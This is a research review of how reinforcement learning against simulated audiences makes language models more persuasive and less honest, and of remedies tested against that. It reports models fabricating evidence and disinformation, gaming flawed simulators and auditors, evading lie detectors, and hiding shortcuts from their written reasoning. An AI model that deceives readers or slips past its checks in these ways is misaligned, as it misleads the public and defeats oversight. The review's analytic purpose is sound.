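Developers simulate audiences mainly because people are slow and expensive. To train one writing model for one task, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, needed 20 reactions to each of 1,024 pairs of texts, or 20,480 in all. When they tested a writing model on people, they paid 40 participants $12 an hour and got 925 usable answers. Their full set of experiments, with 24 trained writing models, took about 75 hours of processor time plus fees for the model that played the audience. A model can also simulate people who are hard to recruit,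 and using one avoids exposing people to a half-trained writing model that might harm them. Zeng et al., who trained their fundraising system on simulated donors, warn that such simulators can be biased, can drift in their behaviour and can react to small changes in the prompt.

### Twenty personas and a vote

El and Zou studied whether competing for an audience makes models dishonest. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write sales pitches based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches based on biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts based on news articles. They instructed the models to be compelling but to stay faithful to the source.

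The audience consisted of 20 personas, short descriptions that GPT-4o-mini had to act out. For each source, the writer produced two texts. Each persona read both, wrote down its thoughts and chose the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like.

The simplest way to train on these choices is rejection fine-tuning on the text that most personas chose and the reasoning that led to it:

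loss_RFT = −log π(winning text | source)

A vote says which text won but not why. El and Zou therefore added a second method, text feedback, in which the writer also learns to predict what each persona thought of the two texts:

loss_TFB = loss_RFT − λ · Σ log π(thoughts of persona i | source, both texts)

The sum runs over all 20 personas, and the weight of the second term, λ, was 1. This term is meant to help the writer learn which parts of a pitch work by training it to predict complaints and praise. But it rewards accurate prediction, not persuasion. El and Zou acknowledge that the writer may simply learn the style of the model that simulates the audience, which may then favour text that sounds like its own.

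### What the headline figures measure

The abstract reports that sales rose 6.3% with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, vote share rose 4.9% with 22.3% more disinformation, and engagement rose 7.5% with 188.6% more disinformation. The table gives the underlying results. Win rates compare the trained writer with the untrained one, so 50% means no improvement. The other rows give the percentage of texts that an automatic check flagged.

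| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, vote only | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, vote only | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** win rate | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| **Elections:** win rate | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
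| Populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| **Social media:** win rate | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The 6.3%, 4.9% and 7.5% are percentage points above a 50% win rate. They do not measure extra sales. The shopping prompt told each persona that it would buy one of the two products, so a pitch could beat its rival without making anyone more likely to buy.

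Some of the gains and harms paired in the abstract also come from different writers. The Llama writer with the 6.3-point sales gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before, while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation came from the other Llama writer. In the election task, the 4.9-point gain came from Llama and the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen. Only the social media figures describe a single writer, Qwen trained with text feedback.

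The percentage increases look large partly because the flagged texts were rare. Disinformation rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. Deceptive marketing rose 14.0%, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran each check three times. In two runs, the rate for Llama's pitches was 2.54% both before and after training, so the entire increase comes from the third.

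The results are more consistent in direction than in size. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and check, under both training methods. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell by 15% to 29% even as the posts became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches also fit poorly with the idea of a bargain between honesty and success, because misrepresentation rose by 40% to 57% while the pitches barely won more customers.

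### How the checks worked

El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the texts with what they call probes, each a single question about a text. Both disinformation probes test whether the text contains numbers or quantitative claims missing from the source. They would flag a correct figure that the model added from outside the source, and miss an invented quotation that contained no numbers. In one flagged case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

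The populism probe checks for charged phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people", which need not be false. The misrepresentation probe tests whether a text recommends, justifies or plays down unfair or deceptive business practices, but the behaviour of interest is making false claims about a product. For example, one pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

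To validate the probes, El and Zou hand-labelled 20 texts for each one, 10 positive and 10 negative. Four probes agreed with the human labels on 18 of the 20 texts, and the fifth, for unsafe encouragement, agreed on 16. This is reasonable evidence that the probes recognise clear examples, but little evidence of how often they raise false alarms, which matter more when the behaviour is rare. If a probe wrongly flagged one clean pitch in 200, false alarms would make up more than half of the flags on untrained Qwen's pitches, and a test on 10 clean texts would probably miss the problem.

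El and Zou also repeated the experiments with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The writers' win rates rose again, usually by more than before. Changing the description of the audience also changed which harmful behaviors the writers learned. Populism increased by 19% and misrepresentation by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%.

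The second set of experiments also indicates how noisy the measurements are. Untrained writers haven't learned from either audience, so their results should be about the same in both sets. Yet the disinformation rate for untrained Qwen's posts was 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other, and for Llama's it was 7.78% and 5.86%. With text feedback, Qwen reached 4.79% both times, which is still a large increase, about 120% above the average of its two starting rates. Llama's apparent improvement mostly disappears when its final 5.53% is compared with the lower starting rate.

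### What human shoppers chose

El and Zou tested one of their trained models, Llama with text feedback, with human participants on the sales task. Participants saw two descriptions of a product, one the model wrote before training and one it wrote after, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy it. Excluding two people who failed attention checks left 38 participants and 49 products. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Simulated shoppers had chosen the trained model's descriptions 55.9% of the time.

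The training carried over well to people in this case. The writing model was trained with GPT-4o-mini playing film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and paid participants liked its writing about as much as the simulated shoppers did.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests, because the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent. Nineteen people judged each pair of texts, and most of them will choose the same text if it is much better than the other. If choices about the same product had a correlation of 0.2, the result would drop from 3.8 standard errors above 50% to 1.8, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

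The test measured only appeal. Nobody bought anything, and El and Zou did not ask what participants believed about the products before or after reading. The test also did not examine whether deception works. The probe flagged 2.6% of this writer's pitches, so probably only about one of the 49 was misleading. Misrepresentation therefore explains little of what participants liked about the trained writer's texts. El and Zou did not show people any of the campaign speeches or social media posts, where the rise in disinformation was larger.

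Simulated shoppers also saw only the pitches, so they could not find out that a watch case was not made of silicone. A real customer can read reviews, return the case and avoid the seller in future. El and Zou suggest that human feedback might therefore teach less dishonesty, but leave this to future work. They also point out that AI assistants may come to shop for people, and a writer trained on a simulated customer would then face much the same audience in use as in training.

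### Arguments that move models but not people

A simulated audience can match people on average and still react to the wrong things. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared models with people in a survey experiment about how accurate information seems. The models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not consistently reproduce their size. This matters for training because, if two tactics both work on people, a simulator that exaggerates the effect of the weaker one will teach the writing model to use it more.

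GPT-4o-mini, which played El and Zou's entire audience, did particularly badly in a test on real arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from the ChangeMyView forum. In each pair, the original poster had credited only one reply with changing their view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong about 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with an expected 50% from guessing. Their agreement with the posters, corrected for chance and with 1 as a perfect score, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

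Nobody could predict these outcomes perfectly from a single post, and some of the unsuccessful replies may have helped to persuade the author later in the discussion. The models also had no personas to act out, since the data contained no personal details. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than they agreed with people, which suggests that some of their errors were systematic.

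That shared pattern weakens the evidence from tests on new receiver models. Researchers often test a trained writer on a receiver model that was not used in training, as Han and colleagues did. *MIMESIS* (2026) and *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* also report success with new simulated users. If models share the same misjudgments, a writer that exploits them will succeed with one model after another but may still fail with people.

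Chen and colleagues also measured which features of a reply were associated with success. An odds ratio above 1 means replies with more of the feature succeeded more often.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Content not in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
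| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

The models reacted to length and links much as people did. They differed most on new content, which made replies more persuasive to people and less persuasive to models. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded 42% of people and 24% of models, but only about 1% of replies were of this kind.

An error of a few percentage points in simulating readers can reverse the effect of training. Suppose that a reply with a new argument persuades 53% of people but only 48% of simulated readers, while a reply that sticks to the original post persuades 50% of both. If the reward is the share of readers persuaded and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.02, training on people would multiply the odds of writing the first reply rather than the second by e^(0.03/0.02), or about 4.5. Training on simulated readers would multiply those odds by e^(−0.02/0.02),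 or about 0.37.

Prompt wording also matters. When Chen and colleagues asked models to predict the author's reaction as an outside observer, instead of playing the author, all eight became harder to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted an argument that had failed to persuade the author in 37.6% of all judgments when playing the author, and in 8.6% when predicting as an observer.

### Targets that give in to repetition

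*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated receivers with people over whole conversations. GPT-5 tried to persuade participants, who in most conditions reported their belief after each of its messages. In about half of the belief histories that the researchers sorted into groups, belief barely changed. In the rest, it shifted a lot early on and then partly drifted back.

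To test simulated receivers, the researchers wrote a deliberately bad persuader that gave no reasons and stated in every turn either that the proposition was true or that it was false. Ordinary prompted models changed their beliefs more in response to these assertions than to GPT-5's arguments. In a conversation about internet censorship, a simulated receiver's belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed at 0.03 when GPT-5 argued with it and rose to 0.92 after the assertions.

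The bad persuader, which made bare assertions, ranked first or second out of six, ahead of several leading language models, when prompted models played the receiver. A model trained to persuade such a receiver could earn a high reward by repeating its claim. Moore and colleagues did not test these assertions on people, but people seem very unlikely to find them more convincing than GPT-5's arguments.

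The researchers' own simulated receiver stores its main belief and a few related ones outside the language model, in a Bayesian network that records how each belief affects the others. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans supports the belief that social media make people stupid. One model call splits the persuader's message into separate claims, a fixed rule updates the network, and another call writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. This receiver's beliefs shifted less in response to bare assertions than to real arguments, and the bad persuader ranked last.

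It is less clear that the network predicts what individual people will believe. GPT-5.4 rated its conversations about as human-like as real ones (81 out of 100, compared with 80) and those of an ordinary prompted model at 65, but these are only one model's ratings of realism. When Moore and colleagues started each simulator from a real participant's beliefs and compared the outcome with that of a similar person, the average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for each of the two prompted alternatives. They call this a pilot result.

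### Customers who never leave

The clearest evidence about decisions with real consequences comes from a Chinese matchmaking service, where an AI sales agent talked to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 of these conversations, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen cut off a sample of them at several points, asked a language model to write the customer's next message, and compared it with what the customer had written. Another model sorted both messages into stages such as resisting, considering and deciding.

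The simulator was fairly accurate for customers who eventually bought. Among those who did not buy, 25% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 14% of simulated ones. Real customers were considering the offer in 22% of their messages, while simulated customers were considering it in 40%. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost.

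The errors were largest just after the agent had made a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones were considering the offer. After a neutral question, the figures were 4% and 5%. Chen did not train an agent on these simulated customers, but a reward based on their interest would make pitching look far more effective than it is, and a model trained on that reward would learn to pitch too often.

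Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient made the simulated customers about as resistant as real ones on average. But it also made eventual buyers too reluctant, and the gap between the simulator's errors for buyers and for non-buyers hardly changed. A developer who checked only the averages would think the simulator was fixed. The study covers one service in one culture, and a language model assigned the stages, although the same pattern appeared with a second model from a different company.

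El and Zou's shopping task went further in the same direction, because its simulated customers had no option to leave without buying.

### Whether personas differ enough and stay in character

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites earlier findings that giving simulated respondents different personalities does not reproduce the full variation of a human sample or of its subgroups. El and Zou's personas may have had little influence on some choices. A biography of a washed-up British actor who hates his old catchphrase contains little information about which watch case he would buy, so the choice probably reflected GPT-4o-mini's default preferences.

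Adding personas to a majority vote reduces random noise but amplifies any bias they share. Suppose a quirk of GPT-4o-mini makes each persona prefer the more enthusiastic of two pitches 60% of the time. If the personas otherwise choose independently and ties are broken at random, the enthusiastic pitch will win the majority vote about 81% of the time with 20 personas and about 98% of the time with 100.

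Personas can also fall out of character. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who are suddenly cured after a few turns. It also cites an earlier attempt to train an AI teacher, in which the teacher could easily persuade the simulated student to adopt a learning style that was simpler to teach. The teacher exploited this to earn reward instead of learning to teach to the student's original style.

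Abdulhai and colleagues measured whether each line fits the persona, whether it contradicts earlier lines, and whether the conversation so far and the original description imply the same answers to questions about the character. Llama-8B rarely contradicted itself in casual conversation, but only 62% of its lines fitted its persona. The researchers trained the simulator with PPO, using the first measure as the reward, and improved its score by 21% to 59%, depending on the task.

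This remedy is poorly suited to persuasion. A receiver rewarded for sticking to its description may learn never to change its mind, and a writer can't learn anything from such a receiver. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes and that real people are less consistent than their simulated ones. A useful receiver has to change its position in response to good arguments but not bad ones, which requires a standard for how much a given argument should change its position.

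### Receivers that follow equations

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, take that standard from psychology and economics. They describe different kinds of people with different equations for changing a belief, and instruct or train a model to follow them. One of these equations, from the economist David Grether, can be written as

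odds afterwards = (odds before)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

where β is a property of the receiver, not the drift penalty from training. If α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. Take a juror who thinks guilt 20% likely and hears evidence that is eight times as probable if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule takes the juror to 67%. A juror who underreacts to evidence, with β = 0.5, reaches only 41%, while one who half-ignores the starting odds, with α = 0.5, reaches 80%.

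Large models could roughly follow such rules from a prompt, but small ones could not. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, giving a higher reward the closer the stated belief was to the equation's answer. Training reduced the models' error by 26.5% on equation settings outside the training range.

To compare the method with people, the researchers again used data from the Old Bailey. They estimated α and β from the verdicts in 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases, and gave models these values. The stronger models then matched the real verdicts 4.7% to 9.1% more often than with persona prompts. Estimating the values from the verdicts themselves may have given the equations an advantage. Verdicts also record only the final decision, so this comparison cannot confirm that beliefs changed realistically before it.

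Training prosecutors on a mixture of these receivers made them 2.5% to 12% more persuasive than training them on Bayesian receivers alone, including when GPT-5-mini was the receiver. The researchers did not have people judge the arguments. In their examples, the prosecutors learned to stress causal links, anticipate objections and use weak evidence more carefully.

The equations specify how far a belief should move for evidence of a given strength, but the model playing the receiver still has to estimate that strength from the text. If it treats a fabricated confession as genuine, it will reach the wrong conclusion even when it applies the equations correctly.

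### A controlled test with people

The best test of whether better simulators produce better results with people is a study of general assistants, not models trained to persuade. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a model told to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on messages real users had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people compared the assistants.

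The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator earned higher rewards in training but won only 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the simulator based on human messages won 58%, and it beat the role-play version 57% of the time.

On a benchmark made from real users' requests, adding personas to the role-playing simulator raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 55% to 61%. Using a larger role-playing model made no clear difference. The simulator trained on human messages raised the win rate to 68%, and a larger version of that simulator raised it to 75%.

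Despite the apparent conflict, the 51% result could be compatible with El and Zou's human test, in which a writer trained on role-played shoppers did persuade people, because the margins of error are wide. El and Zou's task was also easier to simulate, since their shoppers made a single choice between two short texts, while Suh and colleagues' simulated users had to keep up a realistic conversation. Multi-turn persuasion is closer to the second task and may be even harder to simulate. Suh and colleagues used separate judge models to score the conversations, but when the reward is the simulated receiver's own change of mind, the receiver's errors distort the score as well as the conversation.

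Suh and colleagues also found an inexpensive warning sign. Assistants trained on role-playing simulators did much worse when tested with the simulator based on human messages, while the assistant trained on human messages did well with role-playing simulators that were not used in its training. A developer could run the same check on an argument-writing model before paying for a human study, provided that the second simulator was trained on data from people and was not just another role-playing model.

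## Whether the reward can be repaired

Even a perfect simulation of human readers would reward an invented statistic if people believed it. Developers who want honest arguments therefore have to change more than the simulated readers. They can tell the writer model the rules, show it honest examples or subtract reward for misconduct. They can also replace the reward for belief shift with one tied more closely to the truth. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly on small models and with other models as judges.

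### Instructions and good examples

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Wei and colleagues gave their Old Bailey prosecutor models definitions of all 42 persuasion strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any training, this prompt reduced the number of different misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model.

The researchers then trained the prosecutors to imitate demonstrations before reinforcement learning. To make the demonstrations, they had a model argue 200 training cases they had set aside, and kept 614 games in which the auditor found no misaligned strategy. When the games came from the prosecutor's own untrained model, misaligned strategies fell by 19.2% for the 4B model and 27.2% for the 8B model. When they came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, the reductions were 45.1% and 16.4%.

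These improvements wore off once belief shift became the reward. The prosecutors quickly returned to misaligned strategies, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer than the original models did at the same stage of training.

Given the training objective, this is probably because instructions and demonstrations make dishonest text less probable at the start, but the reward still multiplies its probability by the same factor. In the speed-limit example at β = 0.05, lowering the starting rate of invented statistics from 5% to 1% would only have reduced the final rate from 86% to 55%.

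The prosecutors' reasoning still included the rules. In one case, a horse-dealer named Samuel Harvey was on trial for assaulting an attorney named Tawney on 3 November 1849. In its reasoning before the last speech, the 4B model listed the forbidden strategies and wrote that it would make no false claims. It then presented a letter from Tawney's secretary, dated 1 November, that appears nowhere in the evidence. It also claimed that the letter was written a week before the assault, although the date it gave was only two days before, and treated a warning addressed to Harvey as a threat that Harvey had made.

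In its reasoning, the model described this letter as "factual". It could repeat the rule against fabrication, but it either did not recognise the letter as a fabrication or did not act on that knowledge. A developer who read only the list of good intentions would have been reassured.

### Subtracting reward for misconduct

Wei and colleagues also changed the reward itself. Leaving out the small bonus for formatting, it became

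reward = belief shift − 0.3 × (number of different misaligned strategies used in the game)

The auditor supplied the count, and training ran for 200 steps with the rules still in the prompt. The table shows how misaligned strategies and belief shift changed during training. The first row comes from 100 steps with the ordinary prompt, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Training | Misaligned strategies, 4B | Misaligned strategies, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B |
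|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift only | more than +25% | more than +25% | +76% | +132% |
| Penalty | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Penalty, after GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The penalty worked where instructions had failed. Only the stronger model's demonstrations helped, and they helped more when combined with the penalty. Prosecutors trained to imitate their own clean games ended up about where they would have been without that training. With the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations, the two small models balanced persuasiveness and good conduct about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

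The drawback was a much smaller gain in persuasiveness. Some of the lost gain doesn't matter, because a juror who convicts based on an invented confession has been misled. But logical appeals were also associated with large belief shifts in this game, so honest prosecutors should have had room to improve. Wei and colleagues think the models without GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations did not explore enough of the effective honest strategies.

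After training with demonstrations and a penalty, the 4B prosecutor in the Gutteridge case invented no confession or surveillance video in its first two speeches. It relied on the clothes under the bed, the locked room and the defendants' false denials. The juror's belief rose from 0.1 to 0.35 and then to 0.82, and the juror chose to convict. But the two speeches left out Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she had put the bag on her own bed. The game allows prosecutors to withhold evidence, so the penalty does not apply to such omissions.

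Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as dictating a verdict or misstating the burden of proof. Distortive strategies, such as fabrication and misrepresentation, were harder to remove. This may be because a prosecutor can stop announcing the probability of guilt and still have the same case, but removing an invented confession may leave the argument without support it needs.

The penalty may also have been too small to offset the gain from the most effective fabrications. Training on belief shift alone had raised the 4B model's average belief shift against the stubborn juror by 0.37. If a prosecutor could achieve that whole increase with one kind of misconduct, its reward would still be higher after the 0.3 penalty.

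The penalty is also the same for one invented exhibit as for six, because it counts kinds of misconduct rather than instances. GRPO compares each speech with others in its group, so if every speech in the group contains at least one fabrication, all of them lose the same 0.3 and the penalty cancels out. A developer who added such a penalty after fabrication had become nearly universal might see little effect. Penalizing each fabricated claim separately would avoid this problem.

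Penalty training also reduced misaligned strategies in new situations, namely the house-selling and nutrition conversations. The remedies ranked in much the same order when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror.

### Teaching the model to recognise fabrication

Wei and colleagues found that training made the prosecutors worse at recognising their own inventions, so they tried to restore that ability. While training on belief shift, the prosecutors also learned to label claims about a case as true or false. The untrained models had invented the false claims, and the true ones came from the evidence lists.

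Invented evidence averaged about 10 words and real evidence about 33, so a model could have scored well by calling short claims false. To prevent this, the researchers added real evidence with one detail changed, which they labelled false, and reworded evidence, which they labelled true.

The prosecutors became almost perfect at identifying fabrications, but they used nearly as many misaligned strategies per game as prosecutors without this extra training. Penalty training improved prosecutors' conduct but did not significantly improve their ability to detect fabrications.

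Learning to tell inventions from evidence should have helped more if the prosecutors had fabricated mainly because they confused the two. The result suggests that the reward sustained fabrication even when the model could recognise it. But the comparison counted different misaligned strategies rather than how often each was used, so it would miss a drop from six fabrications per game to two.

### Rewarding sound reasoning

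A developer could also target bad reasoning without needing a list of facts. In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained models to avoid logical fallacies, errors that leave an argument's conclusion unsupported by its reasons. For example, someone who credits daily vitamins for never having had the flu is assuming a cause without evidence.

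The training data began with 1,968 short arguments on a range of topics, all assumed to be sound. For each one, ChatGPT wrote four fallacious arguments on the same topic and for the same side, which produced 7,872 pairs of one sound and one fallacious argument. The fallacies covered 13 types, in roughly the proportions found in an existing collection of real examples. The models first learned to imitate the sound arguments and then trained on the pairs, in which the sound argument was always labeled as the better one.

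Ordinary preference training treats every losing argument alike. Mouchel and colleagues wanted the model to learn what was wrong with each one, so they added a second term:

loss = preference loss + λ · classification loss

A small extra layer reads the model's internal state at the end of an argument and predicts which fallacy it contains, if any. For a pair whose losing argument contains fallacy k,

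classification loss = −w_0 · log P(no fallacy | sound argument) − w_k · log P(fallacy k | fallacious argument)

The weight w_k is fallacy k's share of the training data, so the loss penalizes mistakes about common fallacies more. The weight w_0 equals the smallest of these shares. The preference loss comes from CPO, which is similar to DPO but does not need a frozen reference model.

GPT-4 then checked 400 new arguments from each model for fallacies.

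| Model | Imitation only | Best standard preference method | With classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 34.5% | 26% | 17% |
| Mistral, 7B | 32.5% | 27.75% | 19.5% |

In the Llama model, the drop in the overall fallacy rate came entirely from faulty generalisations, which had the greatest weight in the loss. They fell from 27.5% of arguments to 7% after training. All other fallacies together rose from 7% to 10%, with appeals to emotion and false dilemmas each rising from 1% to 2.5%.

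The benefit was smaller on new topics. On 100 topics from a debate website, the Llama model's fallacy rate was 45%, compared with 58% after imitation alone. Faulty generalisations did not fall, and appeals to emotion rose from 7% to 12%.

Better reasoning did not make the arguments less appealing. People preferred the fallacy-trained Llama model's arguments 46% of the time and those from the earlier imitation stage 23% of the time. But they were choosing the argument that addressed the topic and stance most clearly, and nobody measured whether either set of arguments changed minds.

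The arguments were only 5 to 20 words long, which left little room for evidence or qualifications. A writer with a full page has more room to support a general claim, but also to hide a weak step. GPT-4's verdicts are also uncertain. A majority of human annotators agreed with them in 95.5% of cases, but the annotators saw each verdict before judging it. When Mouchel and colleagues classified 200 arguments themselves, they found irrelevant reasoning more often than GPT-4 did.

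A prompt that defined the fallacies, gave two examples and told the model to avoid them cut an untrained Llama 2 model's fallacy rate from 55% to 21% on 100 topics. This was much of the improvement that training achieved, but the test did not reward the model for being persuasive. Wei and colleagues' instructions also helped until a persuasion reward worked against them, and no one appears to have tested whether fallacy training would still work under such a reward.

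### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Another approach rewards a model for leaving the receiver better informed. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, created the house-selling task that Wei and colleagues later borrowed. The seller knows the truth about five features of the house, and a language model estimates what the buyer believes about each one. The main measure of deception is

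belief misalignment = (distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) / number of seller turns

where the distance adds up the buyer's errors across all the features. This measure could catch a seller who misleads with true statements, which a fact-checker would miss. In human ratings of 60 dialogues, it correlated with perceived deception at 0.79, more closely than four other measures did.

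Penalizing the buyer's total error also allows a true claim to offset a false one. Suppose a buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 about each feature of a house. If the seller falsely convinces the buyer that a small house is big, the error for size rises from 0.5 to 1. If the seller also truthfully convinces the buyer that the house is quiet, the error for noise falls from 0.5 to 0. The total error stays at 1, so the reward doesn't penalize the lie.

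Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. The table gives each version's success at the selling task and its belief misalignment, which is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
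| KTO, task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, task success and less deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, less deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline figure, a 77.6% reduction in deception, compares the PPO model with Meta's chat version. The reduction is about 74% when compared with the model the researchers actually trained.

Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe the drop as not significant. Honesty may not be the cause, because the model trained with KTO on task success alone also ended at 0.40. Something else about the training may have made these models worse at selling.

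Training a model to imitate filtered conversations removed about 40% of the misalignment with no measurable downside. This looks better than the result of the demonstrations in the courtroom experiment, but here the model was not then trained on a persuasion reward, which could have undone the effect. By contrast, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instructed to be truthful scored 0.75 on misalignment, slightly worse than the 0.67 the researchers reported for a similar model without the instruction.

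### Rewarding the correct verdict

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* goes further and makes the reward depend on the answer the arguments lead to. The formal rule gives a claim a strength between 0 and 1. The system's verdict is true if the strength is at least 2/3, false if it is at most 1/3, and uncertain if it is in between.

For a true claim, the writer earns the maximum of 100 points if the strength v reaches 2/3. Below that, it earns 300v − 100, so it gains 50 points at a strength of 0.5 and loses 100 at a strength of 0. For an uncertain claim, the writer earns the maximum when its arguments balance out. The writer therefore has a reason not to argue every case as strongly as possible, which it doesn't have under belief-shift rewards.

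Training the writer helped only a little. It raised the share of correct verdicts from 58.5% to 59.1%, which is four or five more of the 750 test claims. On a second set of real-world claims, the share rose from 40.6% to 42.6%. Training the model that scores the arguments helped more, raising the two results to 67.7% and 46.0%. The results were slightly lower when the trained scorer was used with the trained writer than with the untrained one.

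The reward also allows bad arguments for the correct side. The writer argues both for and against a claim, so it can reach the correct verdict by inventing evidence for the truth or by writing a weak opposing case. The researchers leave tying arguments to retrieved sources for future work.

### Fooling the auditor

Once an auditor's findings affect the reward, the writer can earn more by misbehaving in ways that the auditor misses. In the penalty experiment, the same Qwen model played the juror, set the penalties and measured the final conduct. The reported reductions in misconduct would look the same if the prosecutors had partly learned to hide it from this model.

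The human check is somewhat reassuring because it included prosecutors that had trained with the penalty for 100 steps. But the main results come from prosecutors that trained for 200 steps, and the students in the check had seen the auditor's verdicts. A better test would use a different model, or people who had not seen those verdicts, to audit the final speeches.

The exemptions that keep the auditor's count conservative become loopholes once the count determines the reward. For example, a prosecutor is not penalized for an unjustified inference or for claiming that the record lacks something, such as an alibi. In the Gutteridge case, the prosecutor trained with the penalty told the juror that the locked room had no innocent explanation, a kind of statement the auditor is instructed not to count. This is only one speech, and Wei and colleagues did not report how often such statements occurred,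 so it is unclear whether training made them more common.

A related paper, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), reports evasion in a model trained using GRPO and an automatic lie detector. Some of the model's answers were false but used evasive wording or partial truths, and the detector rated them much less likely to be lies. The researchers conclude that such training is safest with a highly accurate detector and a strong penalty for drifting from an honest reference model.

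Both conditions are hard to meet in persuasion. The Qwen prosecutors invented about one claim per game before training, so keeping them close to their starting point would have preserved some fabrication. Demonstrations from a more honest model could provide a better starting point, which may partly explain why the demonstrations worked well with the penalty.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which the training pressure also acted on the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. That pressure acted on the model's account of its conduct, whereas Wei and colleagues penalised the speech that the juror heard. If a prosecutor leaves an invented witness out of the speech to hide it from the auditor, the juror won't hear about it either. But the prosecutor can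 still choose wording that convinces the juror and that the auditor accepts.

### Remedies that need an answer key

The penalty for fabrication depends on a complete list of evidence, the measure of belief misalignment depends on five known facts about a house, and the verdict reward depends on claims with established labels. An essay on the minimum wage has none of these. Economists disagree about how the minimum wage affects employment, and no evidence can settle how many lost jobs a pay rise is worth. Many public debates are about what should be done, but the verdict-reward researchers removed opinions from one of their test sets, partly by excluding every claim that contained the word "should".

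Developers could partly repair the reward by giving the writer a fixed collection of studies and penalising any factual claim that the collection does not support. This would make an open debate more like the courtroom game, without requiring anyone to decide which side is right. But it would also penalise true claims based on other sources, and the writer could still cite only the studies that suit its side. Measuring the reader's beliefs could expose this selective citation, but only if someone knew what a well-informed reader ought to believe, and the two sides often disagree about that.

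Checks for coercion and fallacies need only the argument, so they can apply to any topic. But an argument can avoid coercion and all 13 fallacies Mouchel and colleagues consider, and still cite a study that does not exist.
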